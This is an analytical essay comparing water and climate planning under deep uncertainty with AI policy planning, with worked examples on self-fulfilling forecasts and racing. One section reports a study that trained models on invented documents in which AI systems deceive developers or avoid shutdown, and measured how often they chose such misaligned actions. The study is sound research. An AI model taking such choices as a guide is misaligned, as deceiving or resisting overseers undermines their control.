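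Antarctica has contributed less to past sea-level rise than Greenland or the mountain glaciers, but it is the largest source of uncertainty about future rise, according to the Antarctic Environments Portal. In *From short-term uncertainties to long-term certainties*, Coulon, Klose and colleagues (2025) ran 1,400 simulations with two ice-sheet models, using the same four climate models to drive both. They gave more weight to runs that matched the satellite record. Under low emissions, the median Antarctic contribution by 2300 was 1.10 metres in one ice-sheet model and 0.03 metres in the other. Under very high emissions, the medians were close, at 2.67 and 2.73 metres, but each model's range spanned more than four metres. Coastal planners who assume low emissions and use the same climate models and satellite measurements could therefore still differ by about a metre in the sea-level rise they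 expect from Antarctica by 2300.

A larger comparison of models had a similar problem, with projections for 2100 under high emissions ranging from 0.20 to 0.53 metres. *Neural posterior inference with state-space models for calibrating ice sheet simulators* (Vu, Zammit-Mangion and Gunawan, 2025) attributes this spread largely to differences between the ice-flow models.

The sharpest dispute is about ice cliffs. Floating ice shelves hold back many Antarctic glaciers. If a shelf broke up, it could expose a cliff so tall that it collapsed under its own weight. That collapse might expose another tall cliff behind it, and so on inland. In 2016, two researchers who modelled this process estimated that Antarctica alone could raise sea level by up to a metre by 2100 under high emissions. Five years later, they and several colleagues reduced the estimate to about 0.35 metres.

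In *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable*, Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) recount this history and test the idea with a newer rule for when cliffs fail. In three ice-sheet models, they removed the floating shelf in front of Thwaites Glacier all at once and simulated the next hundred years. The glacier did not retreat in any model. Without the shelf, the ice flowed faster and thinned, which lowered the cliff. Ice would have had to break off 25 times faster to start an unstoppable retreat. In *The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited*, Sun and Gudmundsson (2026) went back to the older rule and found that it predicts retreat today in slow-moving areas where nobody observes any.

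This is fairly strong evidence against a runaway collapse of cliffs at Thwaites this century, but Morlighem and colleagues point out that the ice could still retreat by a different, slower process. In *Mapping tipping risks from Antarctic ice basins under global warming* (2026), Winkelmann, Garbe and colleagues estimate that warming of as little as 1 to 2 °C above pre-industrial levels could commit about 40 per cent of West Antarctica's marine ice to long-term collapse.

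So the physics is not "known" in the sense that the contrast with AI requires. The claim that the uncertainty depends little on human choices holds up better. Coulon and colleagues project that Antarctica will contribute between −0.03 and 0.33 metres to sea-level rise by 2100 under low emissions, and between −0.05 and 0.37 metres under very high emissions. For a wall that must last until 2100, the emissions choices of all the world's governments together therefore make little difference to the Antarctic contribution, although they make a great deal of difference after that.

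Some cities affect how high the sea is relative to their land. Jakarta is sinking by 10 centimetres a year, according to Carbon Brief, because of sprawling construction and groundwater pumping by homes and factories. At that rate, the city sinks as much in four to eight years as the IPCC says the sea is likely to rise this century. Supplying piped water so that people stop pumping may do more about Jakarta's relative sea level than designing a sea wall.

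### Streamflow

Engineers traditionally sized dams by assuming stationarity, which means that a river's flow varies from year to year but the range and the odds stay the same. Under that assumption, they could estimate future flows from a long record. In 2008, Milly and colleagues argued in *Science* that climate change had made the assumption untenable for water management.

A modest change in a river's average flow can make its historical record badly misleading. Suppose yearly flow follows a bell curve with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20. A year below 50 units comes about once in 160 years, and a century of records has roughly an even chance of containing one. If a warmer climate lowers the average to 80 and changes nothing else, such a year comes about once in 15 years. An engineer who relied on the old record would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than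 ten.

The Colorado River, which supplies 40 million people, is the obvious example of physical uncertainty. The drought that began there in 2000 is the region's worst in at least 1,200 years, according to KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026). No twentieth-century record would have led a planner to expect a drought this long and severe. In the summer of 2026, the river's two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, together held less water than at any time since 1957, before Powell existed. Their low levels are weaker evidence of physical uncertainty than the drought is, because withdrawals also lower them.

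None of this is a problem for deep-uncertainty methods, which don't need the old probabilities. The plan that analysts choose also won't affect the snow in the Rocky Mountains.

The uncertainty about how much water will reach a particular city is less purely physical. Federal managers expect to release 6 to 7 million acre-feet from Lake Powell over the next year, well below the historical average, according to KUNC's *Colorado is spared from mandatory cuts as feds finalize Colorado River rules* (2026). (An acre-foot supplies about two households.) They are holding water back to keep the dam's turbines running, and they have also ordered a release of a million acre-feet from Flaming Gorge, a reservoir further upstream. A Las Vegas planner forecasting how much water will enter Lake Mead therefore has to predict officials' decisions as well as snowfall.

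### Demand, reservoirs and levees

Demand is the least physical of the three. A simple forecast multiplies the number of users by the amount each uses, but prices, restrictions and payments can change both. The Imperial Irrigation District, a farming area in southern California, uses more Colorado River water than any other district or city. It has left some of its water in Lake Mead in return for federal payments, and in November 2026 its board continued a programme that could save about 160,000 acre-feet that year, according to KJZZ's *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks* (2026). A forecaster who knew everything about the district's crops and weather could still have missed that saving, because it depended on the board's vote.

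A new reservoir can also change how people use water. *Water shortages worsened by reservoir effects* (Di Baldassarre et al., 2018) describes two ways this can undermine the reservoir's benefits. In the supply–demand cycle, extra water lets people use more, which can quickly cancel the gain in supply. In the reservoir effect, people come to rely so heavily on the reservoir that a drought does more damage than it would have before the reservoir was built.

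A hypothetical town shows how the two combine. It has a supply of 100 units and uses 80. A severe drought cuts the supply by 30 per cent, to 70, and leaves the town 10 short. The town then builds a reservoir that raises its normal supply to 150, and over the next twenty years new housing and farms raise its use to 140. An equally severe drought now cuts the supply to 105 and leaves the town 35 short.

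It is harder to show that a real reservoir caused the growth. Governments tend to build reservoirs where they already expect more people, so some of the extra demand would have come anyway. A planner who attributed all the extra demand to the reservoir would overstate the case against building it.

People respond to flood defences in a similar way, which geographers call the levee effect. A levee makes low ground look safe, people build on it, and a flood that overtops the levee destroys more than the old floods did. If $p$ is the yearly chance of a flood and $D$ the damage it does, a levee that changes them to $p'$ and $D'$ lowers the average yearly damage only when

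$$\frac{D'}{D} < \frac{p}{p'}.$$

If the levee cuts the chance of a flood from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200, the average damage falls unless the value at risk behind the levee grows fourfold or more. Even a fivefold increase would not prove that the levee was a mistake, because the new homes are worth something to the people who live in them. But an analyst who assumed that the town would have the same houses with or without the levee would overstate the protection. The comparison of sea walls at the start of this subject relied on that assumption.

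These responses are real but fairly easy to model. A family that buys a house behind a levee isn't trying to defeat the flood authority, and it wouldn't choose a different house because the authority had predicted the purchase. An analyst can study growth behind other levees, write a response rule such as "building doubles within thirty years", and add it to the simulation alongside the tides.

### Seven states and one river

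Water planners also have to deal with other people who bargain. The seven states that share the Colorado River missed a February 2026 federal deadline to agree on new rules. In August the US Department of the Interior imposed its own framework, which runs to 2036. Its detailed rules for 2027 and 2028 require the three downstream states to use 1.25 million acre-feet a year less. Nevada and two of its water agencies sued within days, according to National Law Review's *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge*. Because the federal plan put most of the cuts on Arizona, the downstream states made a counterproposal to spread them, but California's water agencies could not agree on how to divide the state's share of the cuts, 440,000 acre-feet. The states still sent the federal government a draft in late November. The Imperial Irrigation District had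 stayed out of it, and much or all of California's share will probably fall on the supplier to the Los Angeles and San Diego areas, according to KJZZ's *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (2026). Upstream, Utah's negotiator said new talks made little sense until the downstream states had settled how to share their shortages, according to FOX 13 News's *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired, what happens next?* (2026).

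A planner in Phoenix thus faces strategic uncertainty, because how much water the city gets in 2027 depends partly on whether a farming district in another state thinks it can do better by holding out. The federal plan also changed the behaviour of the people it covered by prompting the counterproposal and the lawsuit. The Interior Department left room for such reactions. It will revise the detailed rules every two years, and an agreement among the states could replace them.

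This bargaining shows that water planners face opponents, but it is little evidence of whether their methods can handle them. Researchers have run defection tests on neighbouring utilities, but these cover a much smaller version of the problem. The states also have some advantages over rival AI developers, because anyone can read the level of a reservoir, a court can order a state to comply, and most moves take months and happen in public.

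Climate adaptation researchers noticed the difficulty long before anyone proposed these methods for AI. In *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, Dessai and Hulme (2004) reviewed the case for attaching probabilities to climate projections and concluded that the question was still open. One obstacle was reflexive human behaviour, meaning actions that information explicitly influences, which they judged "largely intractable in the context of prediction". Their definition covers both a farmer who changes crops after reading a forecast and a government that changes its policy to counter another's. They still saw considerable scope for planning methods that combine conditional probabilities with scenarios.

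Their judgement weakens any argument that AI is different because people react to information about it, since planners of climate adaptation have faced that problem for decades and kept planning. The same judgement also slightly weakens the supporters' case, because success with water may have depended on projects where the reactions happened to be small.

### The physical side of AI

Some uncertainty about AI resembles the uncertainty about ice. Companies decide how much computation to buy, but neither they nor any government can decide how much a model improves when its developers use ten times as much computation. Researchers may find methods that increase this gain, but they have to discover these methods rather than choose them.

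Many questions about safety techniques also have answers that don't depend on what a rival wants. For example, if developers remove instructions for making pathogens from a model's training data, the model may or may not be able to work out the missing steps. An analyst can safely list that uncertainty under X on the XLRM worksheet. The same isn't true of a technique that has to withstand attackers, because whether it works depends partly on what they do.

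Technical facts can still matter through their effect on rivals. In the racing example, holding back was better only if the chance that the rival would detect and copy it was above 25 per cent. Suppose that chance is 40 per cent if extra computation brings small gains, but only 15 per cent if it brings large ones, because the rival would then have more to win by racing. With the original benefits, the country should hold back in the first case and race in the second, though large gains would probably change the benefits too. An experiment on the returns to computation could then help settle a disagreement about strategy, which analysts would overlook if they treated technical and strategic uncertainty separately.

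### Who the planner is

The same driver can be exogenous to one planner and not to another. A city deciding whether to keep offline copies of its hospital records will not affect when the next leading AI model appears, so it can compare its plans column by column. A small foundation choosing between research grants is in nearly the same position. A leading developer can affect the timing, because an early release by one company may lead others to hurry. The US government can also affect it by restricting chip exports or changing the laws that apply to developers.

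Water planners also vary in how much they can influence the uncertainties they face. A gardener in Las Vegas has no more control over the release from Lake Powell than over the weather, but the Interior Department sets that release. London's plans for the Thames Estuary have almost no effect on global emissions, while American or Chinese energy policy has a large one.

A small planner still has to allow for attackers who switch targets. And if hundreds of cities follow the same advice, their joint purchases could change what AI companies build. But the critics' objection is much weaker for most organisations that have to plan for AI than for the few whose decisions could change its course, though those few also make the most consequential plans.

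The table compares three drivers from water planning with three from AI. The entries are rough judgements, for a planner with some influence but no control.

| Driver | Who can change it | How fast | Does publishing the plan change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | All large emitters together; a city, where pumping makes its land sink | Decades to centuries; years for sinking land | Hardly, for any single city |
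| Streamflow | Large emitters, through the climate; dam operators and upstream users | Decades for the climate; months for releases | Not the snowfall, but possibly what other users take |
| Water demand | Households, farms, utilities and whoever pays them to save | Months for restrictions; decades for new suburbs | Yes, if people expect more water or protection |
| Returns to AI computation | Nobody by choice; researchers by finding better methods | Months to years | No, though it may change how much companies spend |
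| A rival's release date | The rival | Days to months | Yes, if the rival learns of the plan and cares |
| AI regulation | Legislatures, agencies and courts, under pressure from companies | Weeks for some orders; years for most laws | Yes, because supporters and opponents can organise |

Water planning and AI planning both face some uncertainties that depend on other parties' decisions and some that mostly don't. Returns to computation are more like sea level than like a rival's release date, and AI regulation resembles the Colorado River negotiations. The clearest difference is speed, because a rival company can change its release date much faster than the seven Colorado River states can negotiate an agreement.

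### A difference of degree or of kind

Analysts of AI policy could measure how much the responses matter by adapting a method from Coulon and colleagues, who used an analysis of variance to divide the spread in their ice projections among its sources. The analysts could combine, say, ten sets of technical assumptions with ten response rules and find the best plan for each of the hundred combinations. If the best plan changed mainly with the technical assumptions, AI would look much like a water problem with unusually active users. If it changed mainly with the response rules, the supporters would have to explain where they expected to learn those rules.

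Even the second result would show only a difference of degree if analysts could estimate the rules. To test whether they can, they could study how companies changed their release dates after competitors' announcements in earlier years, then predict the changes in later years. If their errors were no worse than those for household water use, that would support the view that planning for AI needs more modelling of people but no new kind of method.

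A difference in kind would show up in how other actors responded to learning the planner's rule. Households would probably go on watering their gardens much as before if a utility published its model of them. A rival AI company might change its behaviour as soon as it knew what a regulator expected, and then more data about its past would not help predict what it did next. But Imperial's board might also hold out for a higher payment if it learned that the federal government was counting on its cooperation. If analysts found that pattern in both water and AI, the important division would be between people who ignore the planner's model and people who exploit it, and water planners would already have to deal with both.

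## When a published forecast or plan changes the outcome

People can exploit a planner's model only if they find out what is in it, and deep-uncertainty analysts usually share theirs. Readers who don't want to exploit a forecast may still react to it. If a respected institute publishes a forecast that gives a high chance of a serious AI accident, companies may take more care and the accident may never happen. A forecast that gives a high chance of an arms race may instead lead governments to start racing.

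The sociologist Robert Merton described the second effect in 1948 and called it the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief leads people to act in ways that make it true. One of his examples was a run on a sound bank. In another, white trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions because they saw these workers as strikebreakers. Some of the excluded workers could then find jobs only by crossing picket lines, which the unionists took as proof that they had been right. A forecaster's record is flawed in the same way as evidence, because a forecast that caused the outcome looks as accurate afterwards as a correct forecast that had no effect on it.

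### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Dessai and Hulme's doubt about predicting people who react to information is older than climate policy. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that a public forecast of human behaviour can be correct even if people change what they do after reading it, because the forecaster can allow for that reaction in advance. Herbert Simon showed the same for election forecasts in the same year.

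Let $g(f)$ be the true probability of an event once somebody has published the forecast $f$. The forecast is correct when

$$g(f) = f.$$

At $f = 0$ the true probability can't be lower than the forecast, and at $f = 1$ it can't be higher. If $g$ is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, it must equal the forecast for at least one value of $f$ from 0 to 1. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to forecasts of many quantities at once.

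Suppose companies take more care when a forecast is more alarming, so that the chance of an accident next year is $0.6 - 0.5f$, where $f$ is the published forecast. An institute that publishes 0.6 will be wrong, because the chance then drops to 0.3. If it publishes 0.3 the next year, companies relax and the chance rises to 0.45. Publishing 0.45 the year after brings the chance down to 0.375. If the institute keeps revising this way, its forecasts approach 0.4, the only forecast that is still correct after companies have read it.

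If companies react more strongly and the chance is $0.88 - 1.2f$, a forecast of 0.4 is still correct. But if an institute starts at 0.45 and then publishes the previous year's result as its forecast each year, the chance will be 0.34, then 0.47, then 0.31, moving further from 0.4 each time. The institute could find the correct forecast by moving only halfway towards each new result, which would take it from 0.45 to 0.395 and then to almost exactly 0.4.

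Now suppose the forecast concerns a race between two countries, each of which holds back if it expects the other to. The chance of a race is 0.2 if the published forecast is below 0.5 and 0.8 otherwise. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8 would both be correct, so the institute can't use accuracy to choose between them. It could choose 0.2 because a race would be dangerous, but it would then be making policy, and readers who suspected this might stop believing its forecasts.

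A jump in how people respond to a forecast can also mean that no forecast is correct. Suppose a government will require licences for advanced AI models as soon as the published chance of an accident reaches 0.5, and licensing cuts the true chance from 0.8 to 0.2. Any forecast below 0.5 is then too low, and any forecast of 0.5 or more is too high. Planners create such jumps on purpose when they set triggers, so using a published forecast as a signpost may make it impossible to get that forecast right.

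Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in a model of a whole economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. More recently, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* found that forecasters can always predict social events accurately, however the predictions affect them. Both results can hold because they use different tests of accuracy. In the licensing example, a forecaster who published 0.49 half the time and 0.51 the other half would see accidents in half of all cases. The forecasts would be right on average, but each one would be badly wrong. That might satisfy an insurer with thousands of cases, but not a government deciding once whether to expect a race.

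### Learning from data that the forecast has changed

Machine-learning researchers have the same problem with models that they retrain on new data. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguished two things a forecaster might want in this situation. Let $D(\theta)$ be the data that appear when people use the model $\theta$, and let $\ell$ measure its error on a case $z$. A stable model is the best one for the data it produces itself,

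$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}\, \ell(\theta, z),$$

while an optimal model has the lowest error when every model faces the data that it would produce,

$$\theta_O = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(\theta, z).$$

The stable forecast, the forecast with the lowest expected error and the forecast that prevents the most accidents can differ even when companies respond mildly. Suppose the chance of an accident is $0.6 - 0.5f$, where $f$ is the published forecast, and the institute measures its error by the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for an accident, 0 for none). The stable forecast of 0.4 has an expected error of 0.24. A forecast of 0.425 lowers the expected error slightly, to 0.239, although the true chance is then only 0.3875. The higher forecast makes accidents rarer, and therefore easier to predict. A comment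 on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* makes the general point that a forecaster rewarded for accuracy gains both by being right and by making the world more predictable. An institute that cared only about preventing accidents would publish 1, which would reduce the chance to 0.1 for as long as companies believed the forecast.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved when repeated retraining leads to a stable model. It does if

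$$\epsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

where $\epsilon$ is how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the error around its minimum, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the error changes. For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so $\epsilon$ must be below 1. That is why the institute's revisions settled down when a change in the forecast moved the chance of an accident by half as much, and failed to when it moved it by 1.2 times as much. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this work, points out that the guarantee disappears if any of its assumptions fails. The assumption about the data often does. Decision makers commonly act when a prediction passes a threshold, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a case of this kind in which no stable model exists and retraining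 alternates between 0 and 1 for ever.

A related problem in economics is the Lucas critique, which Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economic models of the time predicted the effects of new policies from relationships estimated on past data. Lucas objected that people take government policy into account when they make decisions, so a new policy can change those relationships. For example, if inflation has usually come with lower unemployment, a government may let prices rise to create jobs. But workers who learn to expect this will ask for higher wages, and the gain in jobs may vanish. An analyst could make the same mistake by studying how AI companies reacted to export controls that surprised them, then using the results to predict how they will react to controls announced years ahead. The usual remedy is to model people's aims and beliefs, as adversarial risk analysis does.

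### Forecasts that may have changed technology

The best-known candidate for a self-fulfilling forecast in technology is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade, and in 1975 he changed the interval to two years. From the 1990s until 2016, chipmakers and their suppliers published joint roadmaps of what each new generation of chips would need and by when. Companies planned their research around those dates, partly because they expected competitors to meet them. The forecast clearly became a schedule, but we can only guess how much slower chips would have improved without it, because no chip industry developed without the forecast for comparison. Publishing a date can help companies coordinate on something physics allows, but it didn't remove the physical limits on processor speed.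 The roadmaps of the early 2000s projected speeds above 10 gigahertz, and ordinary processors stalled at less than half of that because they ran too hot.

For AI, the forecast that people most often discuss in this way is *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes a race between the United States and China that ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo and his colleagues denied trying to bring this about, writing in a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise treats the scenario as a prediction of a race, not an endorsement of one. However, the scenario may still have had unintended effects, just as Merton's bank customers ruined their bank without meaning to.

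According to Axios' *First look* (2026), US Vice President JD Vance read the scenario. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him in an interview whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, and he worried that China might not pause too. One online commentator thought the scenario had failed, because Vance still thought a pause might benefit China. Another was impressed that a vice president discussed a pause at all. Neither reaction shows that the scenario changed his mind, since American officials had talked about beating China in AI for years before it appeared.

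The scenario could start a race by itself only if it also reached Chinese readers. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* describes an article, carried by two large Chinese platforms, that left everything about China out of the timeline. People who knew the scenario only from that article would not have learned that it predicted a race with their country.

Kokotajlo's group has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that it does want to come true. In it, the United States and China make a verified deal that delays superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If enough officials in both countries came to expect such a deal, each country might find it easier to propose one, and the forecast would also be self-fulfilling, in a useful way.

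### Whether talk of a race feeds the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, has warned that the story of a race for decisive advantage could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 2025 he and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China was not racing towards AGI, and that the real race was between American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to lobby against regulation. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by a co-author of his for Transformer, makes a similar case and cites his warning. Verity Harding, who directs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge, also calls the story self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

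For this to be a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, the belief in a race must have been false at first, and there is fairly good evidence that it was. Transformer reports that China's main national plan for AI does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But the heads of several Chinese AI companies have said they want to build AGI, and a government could keep an early project secret.

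The talk must then have changed what Americans do. Companies have used it for that purpose. OpenAI's comments on the US government's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose a bill requiring safety tests because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, though this doesn't prove the warning persuaded him. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives more examples of politicians citing the race to argue for light regulation, including Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to outrace China in innovation and avoid European-style rules.

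Finally, American behaviour must push China into racing, and there is little evidence for this beyond anecdotes. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still says only that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. It also notes that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be surprising in an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues cite Ó hÉigeartaigh for part of their case, so the two sources are not fully independent support.

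Race talk could also make a race more likely for a while without being able to sustain one. Suppose the chance of a race is $0.3 + 0.4f$ when people believe the forecast $f$. If a campaign convinces everyone that the chance is 0.9, the actual chance rises to 0.66. But if people then revise their beliefs to match what they see, the chance falls to 0.56 and continues toward 0.5, the only forecast that matches the chance it produces. For talk alone to keep the world in a race it could otherwise have avoided, a small change in beliefs must at some point cause a larger change in the chance of a race, as it did when the chance jumped from 0.2 to 0.8. Nobody has measured how strongly either government responds, so it is plausible that race talk adds to the chance of a race, but the claim that it creates the race is much stronger.

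### AI models that learn from forecasts about AI

Forecasts about AI can also affect language models directly, because developers train them on text from the internet. If much of that text describes AI systems that deceive people or seize power, a model asked to act as an AI assistant might imitate them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe *Alignment Pretraining* as the first controlled study of this idea. They trained four versions of a fairly small, 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

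The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. They drew the situations from writing about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. The invented documents covered situations like those in one set of questions. The researchers did not base any of the documents on a second set, so that they could test whether the effect spread.

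| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding the documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect, raising the rate of misaligned choices by 6 points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. A model that picked at random would make the misaligned choice 50 per cent of the time. There is stronger evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm, because removing it cut the rate on the held-back questions from 40 to 22 per cent. But the filter removed general discussion of AI and fictional villains as well as forecasts, so the result doesn't show that forecasts were responsible.

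Developers normally train a model further before release to make it helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues did this, then instructed their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model also trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary model. However, when the researchers added the documents about bad behaviour only towards the end of the first stage of training, the increase in misalignment lasted. The results may not carry over to the leading models, because the researchers trained each version only once and tested small models on two-option questions.

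A forecaster who publishes one gloomy essay has little reason to worry about this. The extra documents totaled more than 5 billion tokens, so a 100,000-token essay would have to appear over 50,000 times to match them. The forecaster might have more effect by also describing in detail an AI system making the right decision in a hard case, since documents of that kind made the largest difference.

### Publishing where a plan fails

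Deep-uncertainty analysts use scenario discovery to identify the conditions under which a plan fails, which is more specific than a forecast. A flood authority can publish those conditions without making a storm more likely, but a company that dislikes a planned rule could read them and bring them about, much as an attacker could use a defender's analysis.

Suppose a government plans to limit large training runs. Its analysts find that the limit fails 90 per cent of the time if a leading company moves its training abroad first, and 2 per cent of the time otherwise. If the chance of such a move is 5 per cent, the limit fails about 6 per cent of the time. If publishing the finding raises that chance to 60 per cent, the limit fails about 55 per cent of the time. The government could instead fix the plan before publishing, perhaps by applying the limit to any company that sells in its market.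 If that cut the failure rate after a move from 90 to 10 per cent, the limit would fail about 7 per cent of the time, even with a 60 per cent chance of a move.

The LessWrong proposal concedes that AI companies could use an open planning model to outmanoeuvre think tanks, and might smear them in advance. It suggests that a consultancy might keep its model private, but considers it premature to worry while companies' efforts of this kind are still crude. That may be true of a model with three users, but a company would have much more reason to study the model if the project succeeded and many think tanks built on it.

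Secrecy also has drawbacks. RDM relies on officials and interest groups seeing the results and revising their goals, which they can't do if the analysts hide the most important results. Outsiders also catch mistakes, as the National Research Council did when it found mathematical errors in the US government's model of bioterrorism. Planners might be able to borrow a compromise from software researchers, who report a flaw privately to the company that can fix it and publish after a set period. But a law can take years to fix, and hiding the weaknesses protects little if anyone can download the model and search for them.

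Supporters can reply that a study with thousands of futures makes no single forecast for people to fulfil or defeat. This helps somewhat, because a government that reads that a race happens in only some futures has less reason to start racing than one that reads that a race is coming. However, readers don't always get the whole set, as the Chinese version of *AI 2027* showed, and a journalist could easily report a plan that "fails in 30 per cent of futures" as having a 30 per cent chance of failure. The reply also doesn't cover the recommended plan. Analysts who test thousands of futures still recommend one plan, and companies can react to it.

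Analysts could go further and treat reactions to publication as part of the uncertainty. Suppose an institute doesn't know which of three responses its forecast will get: the mild one, $0.6 - 0.5f$; the strong one, $0.88 - 1.2f$; or the jump from 0.2 to 0.8 at a forecast of 0.5. A forecast of 0.4 would be exactly right for the first two but 0.2 too high for the last. A forecast of about 0.34 would be wrong in all three cases, but never by more than 0.14, which is the lowest maximum error the institute can guarantee. It can find that forecast without deciding how likely each response is. So the logic of these methods still applies to published forecasts, provided that the list of responses includes the true one.

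Researchers could learn much more about how people actually respond to forecasts and to talk of an AI race. A forecasting group with 200 questions about AI companies' decisions could publish its forecasts for 100 of them, chosen at random, and seal the rest until the results are in. If the published forecasts turned out to be systematically too high or too low and the sealed ones did not, publication would be the likely cause. To test the effect of race talk, researchers could randomly give officials a briefing that either does or doesn't describe AI development as a race, then ask each official whether to fund a safety measure that would delay a new model. They would need nearly 400 officials in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference. The experiment would measure what officials say they would do, which may differ from what they do.

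A planner worried about publishing a plan's weaknesses could run a test first. Several teams would play companies trying to get round a proposed rule, and half of them would receive the scenario-discovery results. If the teams with the results succeeded much more often, the planner should fix the rule before publishing them. If both groups found the same gaps equally quickly, keeping the results secret would protect very little.

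## Whether waiting and flexibility pay when rivals are moving

Testing a rule on several teams before publishing it takes time. An adaptive plan takes much more, because planners put off expensive steps until they have learned more. On the Thames this delay does little harm, since no rival can build the barrier first and measuring the sea doesn't make it rise faster. Planners who wait assume that options are worth keeping and that free information never hurts the person who gets it. Both assumptions hold for a planner who faces only nature, but either can fail when rivals are also acting.

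### The value of waiting

Suppose a company can build a project for 80, and the project is equally likely to be worth 120 or 60. If the company builds now, it gains 10 on average. If it waits until it knows the value, it builds only if the project is worth 120, so it gains 40 half the time, or 20 on average.

Now suppose a rival takes the project with probability $r$ while the company waits. Waiting then yields

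$$20(1 - r),$$

so it pays only when $r$ is below one half. The company would have turned down the bad project anyway, so only the chance of losing the good one matters.

That chance grows the longer the company waits. If the rival has a 10 per cent chance of moving each month, the probability that the project is still available is 0.53 after six months and 0.48 after seven. The company should therefore wait for a test that takes six months, but not for one that takes seven.

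Minimax regret doesn't help advisers who cannot agree on $r$ at all, because acting now and waiting have the same largest regret, 10. This occurs for acting now when no rival appears, and for waiting when a rival is certain to appear. As with the response rules, the advisers need a reason to exclude part of the range of $r$.

Economists have studied this problem for ordinary investments. In 2002 Steven Grenadier modelled firms adding capacity in the same uncertain market. In his model, a firm without competitors waits until a project is worth much more than it costs, but firms with many competitors invest almost as soon as a project covers its cost, so waiting has almost no value. Kerry Back and Dirk Paulsen pointed out in 2009 that Grenadier's firms do not react to one another's investments, and that the value of waiting can disappear completely if they do.

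A company can sometimes commit to part of a project and wait on the rest. Suppose it can pay 5 for a first stage that keeps the rival out, then decide about the rest once it knows the project's value. This yields 15, which is more than acting now for any $r$, and more than simply waiting when $r$ is above one quarter. In their 2004 book *Strategic Investment*, which combines option valuation with game theory, Han Smit and Lenos Trigeorgis emphasise that such a stage can also backfire, because an early investment may persuade one competitor to withdraw but provoke another into matching it.

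### Options and information that hurt their holder

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party to a conflict can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy who sees this has less reason to expect an attack to drive the army off.

The racing example shows how a country can lose by keeping its options open. Suppose the rival faces the same benefits as the country and moves first, and the country sees the rival's choice before making its own. If the country is free to choose, it will race either way, because racing gets it 10 instead of 8 if the rival has held back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival has raced. The rival foresees this and races too, so both get 2. If the country had bound itself to copy the rival, the rival would have held back and both would have got 8.

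An adaptive plan can require the planners to act when a trigger is reached or leave them free to ignore it. If they must act, the plan can influence others, who can rely on the response much as the rival relies on the country to copy it. If they may ignore the trigger, they keep their flexibility but lose that influence. A promise to hold back whatever happens doesn't influence the rival either, because the rival then gets 10 by racing and 8 by holding back.

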